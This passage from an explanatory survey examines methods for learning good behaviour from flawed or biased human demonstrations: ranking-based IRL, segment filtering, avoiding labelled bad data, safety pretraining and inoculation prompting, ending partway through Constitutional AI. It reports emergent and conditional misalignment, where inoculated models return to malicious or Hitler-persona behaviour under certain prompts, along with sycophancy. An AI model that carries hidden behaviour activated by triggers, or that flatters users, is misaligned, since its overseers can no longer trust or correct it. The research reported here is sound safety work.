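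However, the two ways of acting are interchangeable in the mathematics. Carer A could be 90 percent optimal and carer B 30 percent, or A could be 10 percent optimal and B 70 percent. Pan and colleagues therefore ask an expert to judge at least one example. For the carers, one answer would settle which way of acting is better, however many carers acted like B. This takes little effort, but all the moral content of the result comes from the person who answers. The method also requires people's conduct to divide neatly in two, so it would not fit a pair of carers of whom one is kind but dishonest and the other honest but cruel.

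### Ranking the demonstrations

Another way to supply the missing direction is to rank demonstrations from worst to best. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, argued that ordinary IRL looks for a reward that justifies the demonstrations, so it inherits their faults. Their method, T-REX, looks for a reward that explains the ranking. A neural network assigns a reward to each situation, and Rᵢ is the total for demonstration i. Training makes the known ranking as probable as possible under the formula

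P(j is better than i) = exp(Rⱼ) / (exp(Rᵢ) + exp(Rⱼ))

This again applies the Boltzmann formula, but to the person who ranks the demonstrations instead of the people who gave them. Once the network has learned what distinguishes bad demonstrations from mediocre ones, it can often extrapolate to behavior better than any in the data. In simulated robot tasks and Atari games, T-REX agents often scored more than twice as high as the best demonstration. For the robot tasks, the ranking came from the true scores, but T-REX also performed well when the researchers added considerable errors to a ranking.

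If somebody ranks kind shifts above cruel ones, T-REX can learn to value kindness even from a home where nearly every shift was cruel. The cruel shifts then serve as a contrast, much as they do in methods that learn from examples marked as undesirable. The researchers also tried ranking demonstrations by time, assuming that a novice improves with practice. That is reasonable for a video game, but if a carer becomes more callous over the years, ranking shifts by time would teach the system to value callousness.

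A second method from this group, D-REX, needs no human ranking. In *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) first clone the demonstrator, then make the clone act at random more and more often. They rank the less noisy versions above the noisier ones and pass this ranking to T-REX. D-REX assumes that the demonstrator does better than chance and that noise makes behavior worse. Both assumptions are usually safe in a game, where random moves soon lead to defeat. D-REX agents significantly outperformed their demonstrators on simulated robots and Atari games.

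With carer B, both assumptions fail. A clone of B is cruel in 70 percent of cases. That falls to 60 percent if half its actions are random, and to 50 percent if all of them are. D-REX would rank the cruelest version highest, learn a reward for cruelty, and train an agent to maximize it. The agent would then be cruel every time, more often than its demonstrator. The same would happen with rolling stops, since a clone that sometimes acts at random stops more often than the drivers did.

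Brown and colleagues proved a condition under which an agent is sure to outperform its demonstrator:

shortfall > e + 2m / (1 − γ)

The shortfall is how far the demonstrator's total reward falls below the best possible, e measures how far the agent's behavior is from optimal, m is the largest error in the learned reward for any situation, and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count less. If γ is 0.99 and m is 0.01, the shortfall must exceed 2 units even if e is zero. The theorem therefore guarantees improvement only if the learned reward is accurate, and in B's case the learned reward has the wrong sign.

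### Keeping the good parts

A carer who loses patience at dinner may have been gentle all morning. Discarding the entire shift wastes good examples, and estimating one level of reliability for the carer treats the gentle and impatient behavior as equally reliable. *Good in Bad (GiB)* (Sojib, Ghattas and colleagues, 2026) addresses the equivalent problem in robot learning, where a person who demonstrates a long task often makes a mistake in only one part of it.

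Their method first gives each demonstration a weight close to 0 or 1, depending on whether its actions, path and end point are consistent with those of the others. It then divides every demonstration into segments that each cover a subtask, such as picking up an object or closing a drawer. For each subtask, it finds the typical pattern in the highly weighted demonstrations and measures how far each segment departs from it, allowing for ordinary variation. It removes the segments that depart furthest, and any standard algorithm can learn from the rest.

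The researchers tested GiB on a real robot arm that had to put a piece of broccoli in a drawer and close it, using 40 good demonstrations and 20 deliberately flawed ones. The robot succeeded in 15 percent of attempts when trained on all the demonstrations and in 70 percent when trained on the segments that GiB kept. Training on only the 40 good demonstrations, the ones perfect labels would select, also gave 15 percent, while a simpler filter that removed whole demonstrations gave 45 percent. Chance may have played a part, since it is hard to see why that filter would beat perfect labels by so much. The gain was smaller across four simulated tasks, where average success was 73 percent with GiB, 65 percent with all the data and 71 percent with perfect labels.

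Sojib and colleagues state that good demonstrations must outnumber bad ones, because they define a bad demonstration as one inconsistent with the majority. In a home where most carers were rough at dinner, their method would remove the demonstrations of gentle care. An earlier method, from *Robust Behavior Cloning with Adversarial Demonstration Detection* by Hussein, Crowe and colleagues, has a similar limitation. It gives low weight to demonstrations that make the combined policy more disordered, such as a demonstration of making tea that leaves out the water. The user has to state in advance how many demonstrations are trustworthy, and even if that number is right, the method identifies the trustworthy ones by their agreement with one another.

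### Declaring how far each person falls short

The method in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) requires only an upper bound on how far each demonstrator falls short of optimal, without assuming any particular pattern of error. It keeps every reward function compatible with all the bounds.

Let dₖ describe how often demonstrator k takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting less. If r is a candidate reward function, the reward that k collects is r·dₖ, which multiplies each frequency by its reward and adds up the results. The shortfall of demonstrator k under r is

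S(r, dₖ) = max r·d − r·dₖ

where the maximum covers every possible way of behaving. Given a declared bound εₖ for each demonstrator, the feasible reward set is

{ r : S(r, dₖ) ≤ εₖ for every k }

Rewards in this set are nonnegative and sum to one, so a bound means the same for every candidate. Each demonstrator defines a set of acceptable rewards, and the method takes the intersection of these sets, so adding a demonstrator can rule out candidates but not restore any.

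Kim and colleagues proved two guarantees, both of which assume that the bounds are generous enough not to exclude the true reward. In the first, if some blend of the demonstrators comes close to ideal behavior and the corresponding blend of their bounds is small, then ideal behavior is nearly optimal under every reward the bounds don't rule out. The second requires enough variety among the demonstrators that, for every seriously wrong reward, some demonstrator would exceed their declared bound if that reward were true. Nobody has to be close to ideal, but the bounds have to be tight, since a very generous bound rules out almost nothing.

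The first experiment used a grid with 20 hidden shortcuts, and each demonstrator knew only one. Performance was measured by how far the truly optimal policy fell short under the learned reward, so lower is better. With the new method, this shortfall dropped from 0.389 to 0.043 as the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20. A standard IRL method based on Boltzmann rationality barely improved, from 0.564 to 0.550, because it learned from the demonstrators' frequent detours. In a second experiment, five demonstrators each knew how to use one of five arithmetic tools and made errors with the others. A small language model trained with the new method preferred the correct answer to a nearly correct one 70 percent of the time on average, compared with 32 percent for the standard method. These demonstrators made mistakes out of ignorance, not malice, and each was right about something the others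 got wrong.

Somebody has to declare the bounds, and doing so means judging who behaves well. Suppose kindness earns 1 and cruelty 0, so that carer A falls short by 0.1 and carer B by 0.7, and somebody declares exactly those bounds. Under the opposite reward, 1 for cruelty and 0 for kindness, A would fall short by 0.9. That exceeds A's bound, so the cruel reward is ruled out, and adding any number of carers like B would not bring it back. But if somebody declares 0.9 for A and 0.3 for B, the cruel reward survives and the kind one is ruled out, because B's shortfall of 0.7 under it exceeds B's bound.

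The number of demonstrators of each kind can still matter in the last step. Even accurate bounds leave some rewards that barely distinguish between the actions, including one that gives cruelty 0.55 and kindness 0.45. To choose among the remaining rewards, Kim and colleagues pick the one under which the average demonstrator does best compared with a baseline, such as random behavior. With A and five Bs, the average carer is cruel more often than chance, so this rule picks a reward that slightly favors cruelty, and an agent that optimizes a slight preference acts on it every time. The rule is meant for baselines much worse than the demonstrators, but random behavior is not much worse than these carers. The method also accepts extra constraints about who outperforms whom, and a constraint that A outperforms B would remove every reward that favors cruelty.

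If the bounds are unknown, the researchers suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while monitoring performance on separate data. This works for arithmetic because anyone can check the answers. Doing the same for kindness requires an independent test of kindness, and a developer who had one could use it to judge the demonstrations directly.

### Outperforming biased decisions

A model of individual lapses would miss a bias that shows only in overall rates. In *Superhuman Fairness*, Memarrast, Vu and Ziebart (2023) instead compare whole sets of decisions, where a set might be one official's decisions on hundreds of loan applications. They aim for a system that is both more accurate and fairer than as many of the human decision makers as possible.

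*Superhuman Fairness* measures fairness in three ways. Demographic parity requires equal rates of positive decisions across groups. Equalized odds requires that people with the same actual outcome have the same chance of a positive decision, regardless of group. Predictive rate parity requires decisions to predict the outcome equally well in each group. These standards conflict, so a designer usually has to decide how much of one to give up for another. The paper tries to avoid this choice by improving on people's decisions by every measure at once.

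For each measure k, let fₖ be the amount of error or unfairness, so that lower is better. Training minimizes a quantity called subdominance, averaged over the human decision sets:

Σₖ max(0, αₖ [fₖ(system) − fₖ(human)] + 1)

A term reaches zero only when the system beats the human on that measure by a margin of 1/αₖ, and training adjusts the margins too. Unlike the Boltzmann model, this formula can't lead to the conclusion that people discriminate because discrimination is good, since the designer has already specified that a smaller gap between groups is better.

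Memarrast and colleagues tested the method on two standard datasets, one for predicting income from census records and the other for predicting whether defendants would reoffend. On each, they compared the method with 50 sets of decisions, with and without added errors. It beat 96 to 100 percent of the sets on accuracy and all three fairness measures at once. The best of five competing methods beat 42 and 86 percent of the sets on the census data, and 100 and 88 percent on the reoffending data.

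However, the researchers generated these decisions with existing fairness algorithms rather than collecting them from people, and added errors by randomly changing some outcomes and group labels. Unlike prejudice, such random errors don't consistently favor one group. The method assumes that decision makers are well-intentioned, and the researchers acknowledge that if they aren't, the method could outperform them on every measure and still be unfair. For example, if officials approve 60 percent of one group and 30 percent of another, equally qualified group, a system that approves 60 and 35 percent is fairer than the officials but still unfair. The method also ignores any kind of unfairness that nobody thought to measure.

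### When the model of the person is false

Some human failings follow known patterns that a model can include explicitly. One is hyperbolic discounting, in which something D days away feels only 1/(1 + kD) as good or bad as it would today. If k is 1, doing a tedious job today feels like 1 unit of unpleasantness, but doing it tomorrow feels like only half a unit. When tomorrow comes, it feels like 1 unit again, so the person keeps putting it off.

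*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), by Owain Evans and colleagues, introduced a model that infers people's preferences together with their false beliefs and how much they discount the future.

A person who gives in to temptation may visit one restaurant more often than another that would be better for them. The model can represent this, so it doesn't have to equate what people do most often with what they value most. In principle, it could also represent a driver who means to stop at every stop sign but gives in to haste each time.

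A modeler who treats the demonstrator as imperfect still has to choose the right imperfection. In an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans describe Alice, who has nine days to write a paper and writes it on the last. They compared two models of her. The first assumed that she acts optimally apart from random noise, and after six days of delay it assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the paper. The second allowed for hyperbolic discounting and never assigned that a high probability. When Alice finally did the work, the first model treated her whole record as noise, and its estimate returned to roughly where it had started.

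A model can predict behavior accurately and still be wrong about the person's values. Suppose somebody does boring work for 99 days to reach a goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring work predicts 99 percent of the days correctly. A model that includes the goal could get every day right, but small errors elsewhere in the model might make its score worse than the first model's. If a shortcut to the goal then appeared, the first model would predict that the person would ignore it.

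Steinhardt and Evans also discuss a pilot who hits back by reflex when somebody attacks him. Whether the blow reveals anything about his values depends on what happened in his mind beforehand, which a video can't show. A system makes a contested assumption about him whether it treats the blow as a deliberate choice or dismisses it as a reflex.

Steinhardt and Evans's hardest case is Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if an effective treatment were available. The theory that he values smoking and the theory that he is addicted and does not value it both predict his behavior well in a wide range of circumstances. They argue that standard IRL would not discover his true values even with unlimited data, and that people decide between the theories using their own experience of addiction and of what others care about.

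One proposal they mention is to give more weight to choices people make after long reflection, perhaps with expert advice or a trial period. This would help with Bob if he regrets smoking whenever he thinks about it, and with a driver who rolls through stop signs out of habit. It would help less with fraud, which people may plan carefully for months.

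## Keeping bad examples and labeling them as bad

When people plan a fraud for months, their conduct looks deliberate and consistent, so a learner that treats misconduct as noise is likely to conclude that they value fraud. If somebody labels the fraudulent records as fraud, the learner doesn't have to infer from their number or consistency whether to copy them.

Labeling bad examples also preserves information that deleting them would destroy. A bank clerk who has studied forged checks is more likely to recognize one than a clerk who has handled only genuine checks. Similarly, a learner that has seen wrongdoing labeled as wrong might recognize and avoid conduct that it would otherwise engage in unknowingly. The risk is that the learner picks up the conduct and ignores the label.

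### Demonstrations to avoid

Inverse reinforcement learning from failure, which Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson introduced in 2016, uses a set of successful demonstrations and a set of failed ones. It searches for a reward function whose best policy resembles the successes and differs from the failures.

Sorting every recording into two sets takes a lot of work. SafeDICE, a method from 2023, needs only a set of demonstrations labeled as bad and a larger unlabeled collection that mixes good and bad. *UNIQ* (Hoang, Mai and Varakantham, 2024) explains that SafeDICE gives the bad behavior a negative weight, combines it with the unlabeled behavior, and imitates the result.

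The amount the method subtracts matters a great deal where misconduct is common. Suppose 99.5 percent of the unlabeled approaches to a stop sign are rolling stops. Subtracting exactly that share leaves only full stops. Subtracting 98 percentage points leaves 1.5 points of rolling stops and 0.5 points of full stops, so the car would still roll through three times in four.

Hoang and colleagues' own method, UNIQ, moves away from the bad demonstrations instead of imitating a remainder. It chooses a policy π and a reward function r together to minimize

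L(π, r) = E_bad[r(s,a)] − E_π[r(s,a)] − H(π) + ψ(r)

The first term is the average reward of the bad demonstrations, and the second is the average reward of the learner's behavior. H(π) measures how random the policy is, so subtracting it discourages the learner from settling on one action without good reason. The last term, ψ(r), keeps the rewards from becoming extreme. Minimizing the total means finding a reward that is low for the bad demonstrations and a policy that earns as much of it as possible. Hoang and colleagues proved that this is equivalent to maximizing a statistical distance between the learner's behavior and the bad behavior, with the same H(π) term for randomness.

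A small set of bad demonstrations gives a poor estimate of the first term, so UNIQ estimates it from the unlabeled collection. It trains two networks to calculate how much more common each action is in the bad set than in the unlabeled one. In the stop sign example, this ratio is about 1.005 (1/0.995) for rolling and zero for stopping, so the two actions are easy to tell apart in principle, even though hardly anybody stops.

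In its last step, UNIQ imitates the unlabeled records, giving more weight to actions that score well under the learned reward. With 995 rolling stops and five full stops, each full stop needs more than 199 times the weight of a rolling stop for the car to make a full stop more often than not.

Hoang and colleagues tested UNIQ in Safety-Gym, where simulated robots drive to a goal or press buttons and incur a cost for hitting hazards. A demonstration counted as bad if its total cost exceeded a threshold. The table shows the results for an unlabeled collection of 400 safe demonstrations and 1,600 bad ones. Return measures success at the task.

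| Task | Cloning all unlabeled data (return / cost) | SafeDICE (return / cost) | UNIQ (return / cost) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, goal | 27.1 / 48.8 | 27.0 / 46.8 | 23.4 / 27.1 |
| Car robot, goal | 34.1 / 52.0 | 33.5 / 50.5 | 27.9 / 31.0 |
| Point robot, buttons | 29.2 / 118.7 | 28.8 / 114.6 | 10.3 / 19.1 |
| Car robot, buttons | 21.0 / 191.4 | 21.4 / 198.1 | 5.1 / 65.8 |

UNIQ had the lowest cost on every task, but on the button tasks it also lost most of the return. Hoang and colleagues explain that only the bad demonstrations earned high returns there, so avoiding them left no high-return option. Avoiding bad behavior is therefore an incomplete goal, because a carer could avoid handling residents roughly by never touching them.

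In a further test, UNIQ reached a lower cost than a clone trained only on safe demonstrations, which directly supports keeping bad examples. Hoang and colleagues attribute the difference to the clone having no way to avoid what it had never seen. UNIQ also reached a lower cost than competing methods on two tasks with speed limits, where it needed only five demonstrations labeled as bad.

Hoang and colleagues warn that UNIQ could reinforce biased or harmful behavior if nobody has clearly defined which demonstrations are undesirable. They also note that a bad demonstration may contain good actions, which UNIQ may then learn to avoid.

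*OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) limits the loss of return by combining imitation with avoidance of bad behavior. It learns a cost for each action by comparing a labeled bad demonstration with an unlabeled one, and is trained so that the bad one probably has the higher total cost. T-REX uses the same formula to learn from rankings, but with rewards instead of costs. The policy then imitates the unlabeled demonstrations and is penalized for its expected cost.

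On six simulated tasks with speed limits or hazards, OSIL's safety was close to that of an algorithm given the true rewards and costs. It improved on the best competing method by a factor of nearly 2.8, though the comparison did not include UNIQ. Performance declined gradually as the number of bad demonstrations fell from 50 to five.

OSIL assumes that the unlabeled demonstrations are mostly successful and, on average, less costly than the bad ones. At the stop sign, 99.5 percent of its comparisons would be between two rolling stops, and it would learn nothing from them. In all these experiments, a program could also measure the misconduct as a speed or a collision, so nobody had to make a judgment such as whether a remark was cruel.

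### Good and bad tags in pretraining

A language model can learn from labels without a reward function. In conditional training, which Korbak and colleagues applied to pretraining in 2023, a program scores each piece of text and puts a "good" or "bad" tag in front of it. The model learns to predict text given its tag, and when people use the model, the developer supplies the "good" tag. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports that conditional training produced less toxic text than fine-tuning did in models of around 100 million parameters.

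Tags are only as accurate as the classifier that assigns them. If the filter that caught 90 percent of bad examples assigned tags instead, 0.21 percent of the text tagged as good would still be bad, and a perfect imitator would reproduce it at that rate. Conditional training therefore gives the model no cleaner a target than filtering does, but the model can also learn from the text a filter would have discarded, including the good examples.

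### What Safety Pretraining adds to filtering

Maini and colleagues combined tags with several other treatments in a 1.7-billion-parameter model. They had a language model and a smaller classifier each score web text for harmfulness from 0 to 5, and kept the higher score. Another language model rewrote text that scored 1 to 3 to explain what was harmful about it. For instance, a web page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent tells a child about racism.

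They turned the worst text, scored 4 or 5, into dialogues in which one speaker makes a harmful request and the other declines and explains why. They then rewrote these dialogues as articles, which they call moral education. They also inserted a marker meaning "potentially unsafe content" at random points in the harmful text, at a rate of 5 percent of its length.

The marker also helps steer the finished model. As the model writes, a search procedure considers several possible continuations and calculates how likely the marker is to come next after each. It discards the half most likely to be followed by the marker and keeps the most natural ones among the rest.

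After pretraining, every version went through the same kind of instruction training, which included examples of refusals, and then almost never complied with harmful requests. Differences appeared after Maini and colleagues trained the models a little further on school mathematics problems, which are unrelated to safety. The table shows the share of harmful requests that each version complied with after this further training. From the third row on, each version adds something to the one above.

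| Pretraining data | Compliance with harmful requests |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Plus rewritten text | 33.6% |
| Plus refusals | 25.1% |
| Plus moral education | 20.0% |
| Plus harmfulness markers | about 8% |

Filtering alone made the model worse. Maini and colleagues argue that this happened because a model can't learn how to respond to unsafe text if it has never seen any. The filter's strictness may also have contributed. It kept only text with the lowest of six scores, so it must have removed much valuable text along with the harmful text.

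About two thirds of the improvement over filtering came from the rewritten text, refusals and moral education, all of which replace bad examples with good ones. This agrees with Tice and colleagues' finding that adding examples of well-behaved AI helps more than filtering. The other third came from the markers, though that share might have been different if the researchers had added them first. The timing of the markers also mattered, as the model complied with about 30 percent of harmful requests after the mathematics training when they appeared only in instruction training.

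The test measures whether a model helps people who ask for something harmful, not whether it is cruel or dishonest to someone who makes an ordinary request.

### Inoculation prompting

In inoculation prompting, the developer fine-tunes the model with an added instruction to produce the bad behavior in the examples, and later removes the instruction. The hope is that the model will learn the behavior as a response to the instruction, not as a general habit. This method doesn't require a special marker or a new round of pretraining.

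*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) showed this with mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained on them began to answer other questions that way. When the researchers added "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example and removed it after training, the model answered in English but still often used capitals.

The proposed mechanism follows from the loss that language models minimize. Suppose a model gives an insult a probability of 0.01 after an ordinary request. The loss on that insult is −ln 0.01, or about 4.6, so training on it changes the model a good deal. If an instruction to be insulting raises the probability to 0.9, the loss is only about 0.1, and training changes the model little. Tan and colleagues' tests fit this account, because an instruction that described the bad behavior worked and a similar one that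 left it out did not.

They also used the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow flaw leads to broad misbehavior. The instruction almost eliminated the broad misbehavior in three cases, one of which involved code with security flaws. The narrow flaw remained, probably because the instruction described malice in general rather than insecure code.

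Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method on real human misconduct in another paper from the same month, also titled *Inoculation Prompting*. They collected 24,000 posts and replies from Change My View, a Reddit debate forum, choosing replies that were both persuasive and toxic. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write such replies, with instructions such as "Write a very mean and disrespectful response to this post".

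Four of their five instructions made the finished model less abusive than the simpler remedy of training on the unmodified examples and asking for respectful replies afterwards. A language model also judged the replies to be slightly more persuasive. Asking for a reply that would "trigger a moderation API" did not work.

Wichers and colleagues found that instructions which drew more bad behavior from the original model usually did more to keep the model from learning that behavior in training. The correlation ranged from 0.57 to 0.90 in the four cases where they could measure it properly. Developers can use this to choose an instruction, but small changes in wording can still matter. In a test of whether models agree with users' wrong answers, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

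The method can't address faults that nobody has noticed, because developers have to know what the bad behavior is before they can describe it. In two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested, inoculation also made the model more likely to misbehave when asked to. Preliminary experiments suggested that the protection weakens with longer training.

### How the bad behavior comes back

Follow-up studies in 2026 found that inoculated models often keep the bad behavior and show it under particular conditions. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (*Conditional misalignment*, 2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" instruction. The model behaved well with no instruction but misbehaved when the researchers told it "You are a direct, honest assistant". The original model and one trained on secure code did not misbehave when given that instruction.

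In another experiment, they trained the model on ordinary examples mixed with 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler in 31 percent of responses to questions formatted like those 90 examples. When training included the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", seven of ten models gave that name in at most 1 percent of responses. Restoring the instruction after training raised the figure to nearly 100 percent. Even the opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, often brought the persona back.

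The leak was smaller when the model itself had written the training examples. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions. When GPT-4.1 had written those answers, restoring the exact instruction led to misaligned responses to unrelated questions 11.6 percent of the time, compared with 21.6 percent when a different model had written them. They report that Anthropic has used inoculation in training its commercial models, where the examples probably came from the models themselves. But records of human behavior come from people, so the higher rate is likely to be a better guide to the leak from training on them.

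Part of the benefit may not come from inoculation. Riché and Warncke (2026) found in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* that any fixed instruction during training can tie what a model learns to that instruction. Removing the instruction then removes the bad behavior, but may also remove the good behavior the developer wanted. They tested varying the wording as a countermeasure. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Don’t Inoculate Everything* attributes both the leak of bad behavior and the loss of good behavior to using the same instruction on every example, which doesn't show the model when the bad behavior applies.

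Even when inoculation suppresses a fault, it may not teach the right conduct. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* examined models that agree with users' false claims and found that inoculation rarely led them to reject the claims and give the right answers. The instruction also may not account for the bad examples if the original model refuses to misbehave on request. The instructions tested in *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) often failed to produce the bad medical advice, or the broader misbehavior, that they described.

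*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) describes a repair for inoculated models that still behave badly under some prompts. The repair restores the inoculation instruction and trains the model to respond as it would without that instruction. *Sealing conditional misalignment in inoculation prompting* (Gautam and Shah, 2026) summarizes this work and calls the repair cheap and effective. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts that brought back more of the bad behavior also produced internal states closer to those the original instruction produced, which may help developers find the prompts that need the repair.

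In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) invented a marker and, before fine-tuning, trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents explaining that AI systems misbehave for research purposes when the marker is present and behave well otherwise. They then fine-tuned the model on dangerous medical, financial and sporting advice with the marker in place. Without the marker, the model gave bad advice 21 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for a model that had seen the same instructions but not the documents. Harmless habits in the same examples, such as answering in German, carried over as intended.

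However, ordinary inoculation prompting worked better. Prompts similar to those in the training data also brought back some of the bad behavior, and the benefit did not reliably appear in models of 30 billion and 550 billion parameters from the same family. Carefully teaching a model what a marker means therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will limit bad behavior to text with that marker.

### Does exposure make a model easier to correct?

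Unlike these studies, *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) varied how much bad material a model saw in pretraining and then compared how well it responded to correction. The model had about 1 billion parameters. The researchers kept the amount of clean web text constant and added different amounts of posts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse, which made up from 0 to 25 percent of the total. They trained each version twice.

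The 4chan posts carried no labels in pretraining. The researchers used labels only afterwards, in a technique called steering. They used text that people had marked as toxic or harmless to find directions in the model's internal activity that separate the two, then pushed the activity toward the harmless side as the model wrote. They also tried a written instruction to be respectful, supervised fine-tuning, and training on pairs of better and worse responses.

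The table compares the model trained on clean text with the one trained on 10 percent 4chan posts. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher scores mean more toxic text. The two numbers in each cell come from two sets of 3,000 prompts, ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts.

| Correction | Clean text | 10% 4chan posts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 / 31.2 | 49.5 / 46.1 |
| Written instruction | 32.1 / 31.0 | 29.1 / 24.8 |
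| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 / 28.0 | 37.6 / 25.8 |
| Training on pairs | 38.9 / 29.7 | 27.5 / 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 / 24.8 | 16.3 / 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 / 13.3 | 2.6 / 7.1 |

Training on 4chan posts made the uncorrected model considerably more toxic, raising its RealToxicityPrompts score by almost half. After any of the corrections, though, it was less toxic than the model trained without those posts. With steering, toxicity was lowest when 4chan posts made up 10 percent of the training data. Larger shares gave worse results, but still better than using none. Tice and colleagues found a similar reversal after post-training in their model trained on additional stories about bad AI.

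Strong steering makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text, and it damaged the 4chan model more than the clean one. It is fairer to compare the 4chan model under weak steering with the clean model under medium steering. The 4chan model was still less toxic, scoring 16.3 against 28.3 on the first set of prompts and 20.1 against 20.4 on the second, and it predicted ordinary text slightly better. The advantage therefore seems real, although it is very small on the second set.

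Li and colleagues think that a model trained on little toxic text represents toxicity poorly, mixed up with unrelated ideas, so that suppressing it disturbs those ideas too. In support of this, simple classifiers that read the model's internal activity detected toxic text more accurately when the model's training data included 4chan posts. The versions with 4chan posts also trained on more text in total, so some of the benefit may have come from additional text of any kind.

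Whether to include 4chan posts in the training data depends on whether the steering will stay in place. A company that runs its own model can apply steering to every response. If it releases the model's weights, anyone can turn the steering off, and the version trained on 4chan posts would then be worse to have released than the version trained without them.

### When ignorance is enough

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, seemingly reached the opposite conclusion. They removed medical knowledge from pretraining as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, in models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Their best method replaced individual medical tokens with a blank marker and did not train the model to predict them. Ordinary training could match the largest filtered model's performance on medical text with about 1/7,000 of the computation,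 compared with about 1/30 when whole documents were deleted.

Rathi and Radford trained the models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. If ignorance made models harder to control, the filtered models should have had trouble learning this. The model with medical tokens removed refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary questions. But the model with whole documents removed refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

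Rathi and Radford argue that this is compatible with the results on toxicity. To refuse medical questions, a model only has to detect that the material is unfamiliar. Toxic text mostly uses words that appear elsewhere in the model's training data, so the model has to recognize how people are using them. Further tests fit this explanation, since models trained on filtered data could distinguish medical text from other text almost as well as the unfiltered model but struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease.

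Cruelty and dishonesty are more like toxicity than medicine in this respect, because a lie can consist entirely of familiar words. Keeping a model ignorant may therefore work well to prevent it from giving instructions for a weapon but poorly to prevent it from deceiving a customer. A model that refuses whatever is unfamiliar also can't help someone find out whether an email is a scam.

The pretraining experiments all used models of at most 1.8 billion parameters, far smaller than current commercial ones, and covered abusive language, harmful requests and medical knowledge. Inoculation has been tested on much larger models, but mostly with insecure code, bad advice and false answers written by researchers or other models. The Reddit replies are the main exception. None of these studies dealt with a bias that appears only in overall rates, and labels on single examples seem unlikely to help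 with one.

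## Judging behavior against written principles

Somebody has to choose a standard before anyone can label an example as bad. In the experiments on labeled data, that standard was a speed limit, a toxicity score or a researcher's list of harms. Records of behavior can't supply a standard, because they show only what people do. Some developers therefore write the standard down first. A model then judges conduct against the written principles, and training follows those judgments, however common the conduct is.

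### Mimetic and anchored alignment

*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) points out that "values" can refer to what people see as desirable or to ethical principles. Observation can establish only the former. *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2018) uses this difference to distinguish two kinds of method. A mimetic method imitates human activity that bears on values, including behavior, survey answers and what people say about right and wrong. An anchored method ties the system's conduct to things that matter in their own right, such as honesty, fairness and health. A mimetic system would be as honest as the average person, while an anchored one would always be honest, apart from familiar exceptions such as misleading a gunman who asks where your spouse is.

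Kim and colleagues argue against imitation on the grounds that facts alone never settle what anyone ought to do, so "few people tell the truth" doesn't imply that lying is ethical. One could fill the gap by adding the premise that machines ought to have our values. They reply that ordinary behavior includes a small but significant amount of cheating, which would do harm if machines copied it. People also don't want to have all the values they observe in one another, so following the premise would give machines values that people themselves reject. A defender of imitation could limit the premise to people's better values, but would then need a standard for "better" that doesn't come from the record of human behavior.

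Kim and colleagues use Microsoft's chatbot Tay as an example of imitation gone wrong. Twitter users sent it racist and misogynistic messages, and it began to reply in kind. A robot wheelchair successfully learned to keep right by watching pedestrians, but only because its designers had it watch considerate ones. Kim and colleagues suggest that it would have become a "demon wheelchair" if it had learned on a crowded New York street. They call such a method hybrid because the designers set the standard when they chose whom the wheelchair would imitate. Data curation is hybrid in the same sense.

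An anchored method needs principles that don't come from watching people. Kim and colleagues propose deriving some from logic. Under their generalization principle, an action is acceptable only if the person could rationally believe that the reasons for it would still hold if everyone with those reasons acted the same way. For example, a thief might take a watch from an open display because it is easy to get away with. This fails the test because if everyone did the same, the shop would install security and stealing would no longer be easy.

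Observation still matters when someone applies the principle. In some countries, drivers push into moving traffic without waiting for a gap, and other drivers expect it and make room. The practice passes the test there because it is already general and traffic keeps flowing. The rolling stop is less clear. A driver who rolls through on the assumption that everyone else will stop fails the test, since nobody would stop if everyone reasoned that way. But a driver who rolls slowly and looks both ways, in a town where everyone does this and allows for it, might pass. A principle can therefore conflict with the traffic code, and someone still has to choose which to follow.

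### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic based a language model's training on a short list of written principles. The usual method at the time was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of responses, a "preference model" learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning trains the assistant to write responses that the preference model scores highly. Bai and colleagues kept human comparisons for helpfulness but used a model's judgments for harmlessness.

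They started with a model that had learned only to be helpful and would often comply with harmful requests. The supervised stage had five steps:

1. The researchers gave the model a request that invited a harmful response. They used 182,831 of these, of which people had written 42,496 and a language model the rest.
2. The model drafted a response. In one example, it recommended an app for breaking into a neighbor's wifi.
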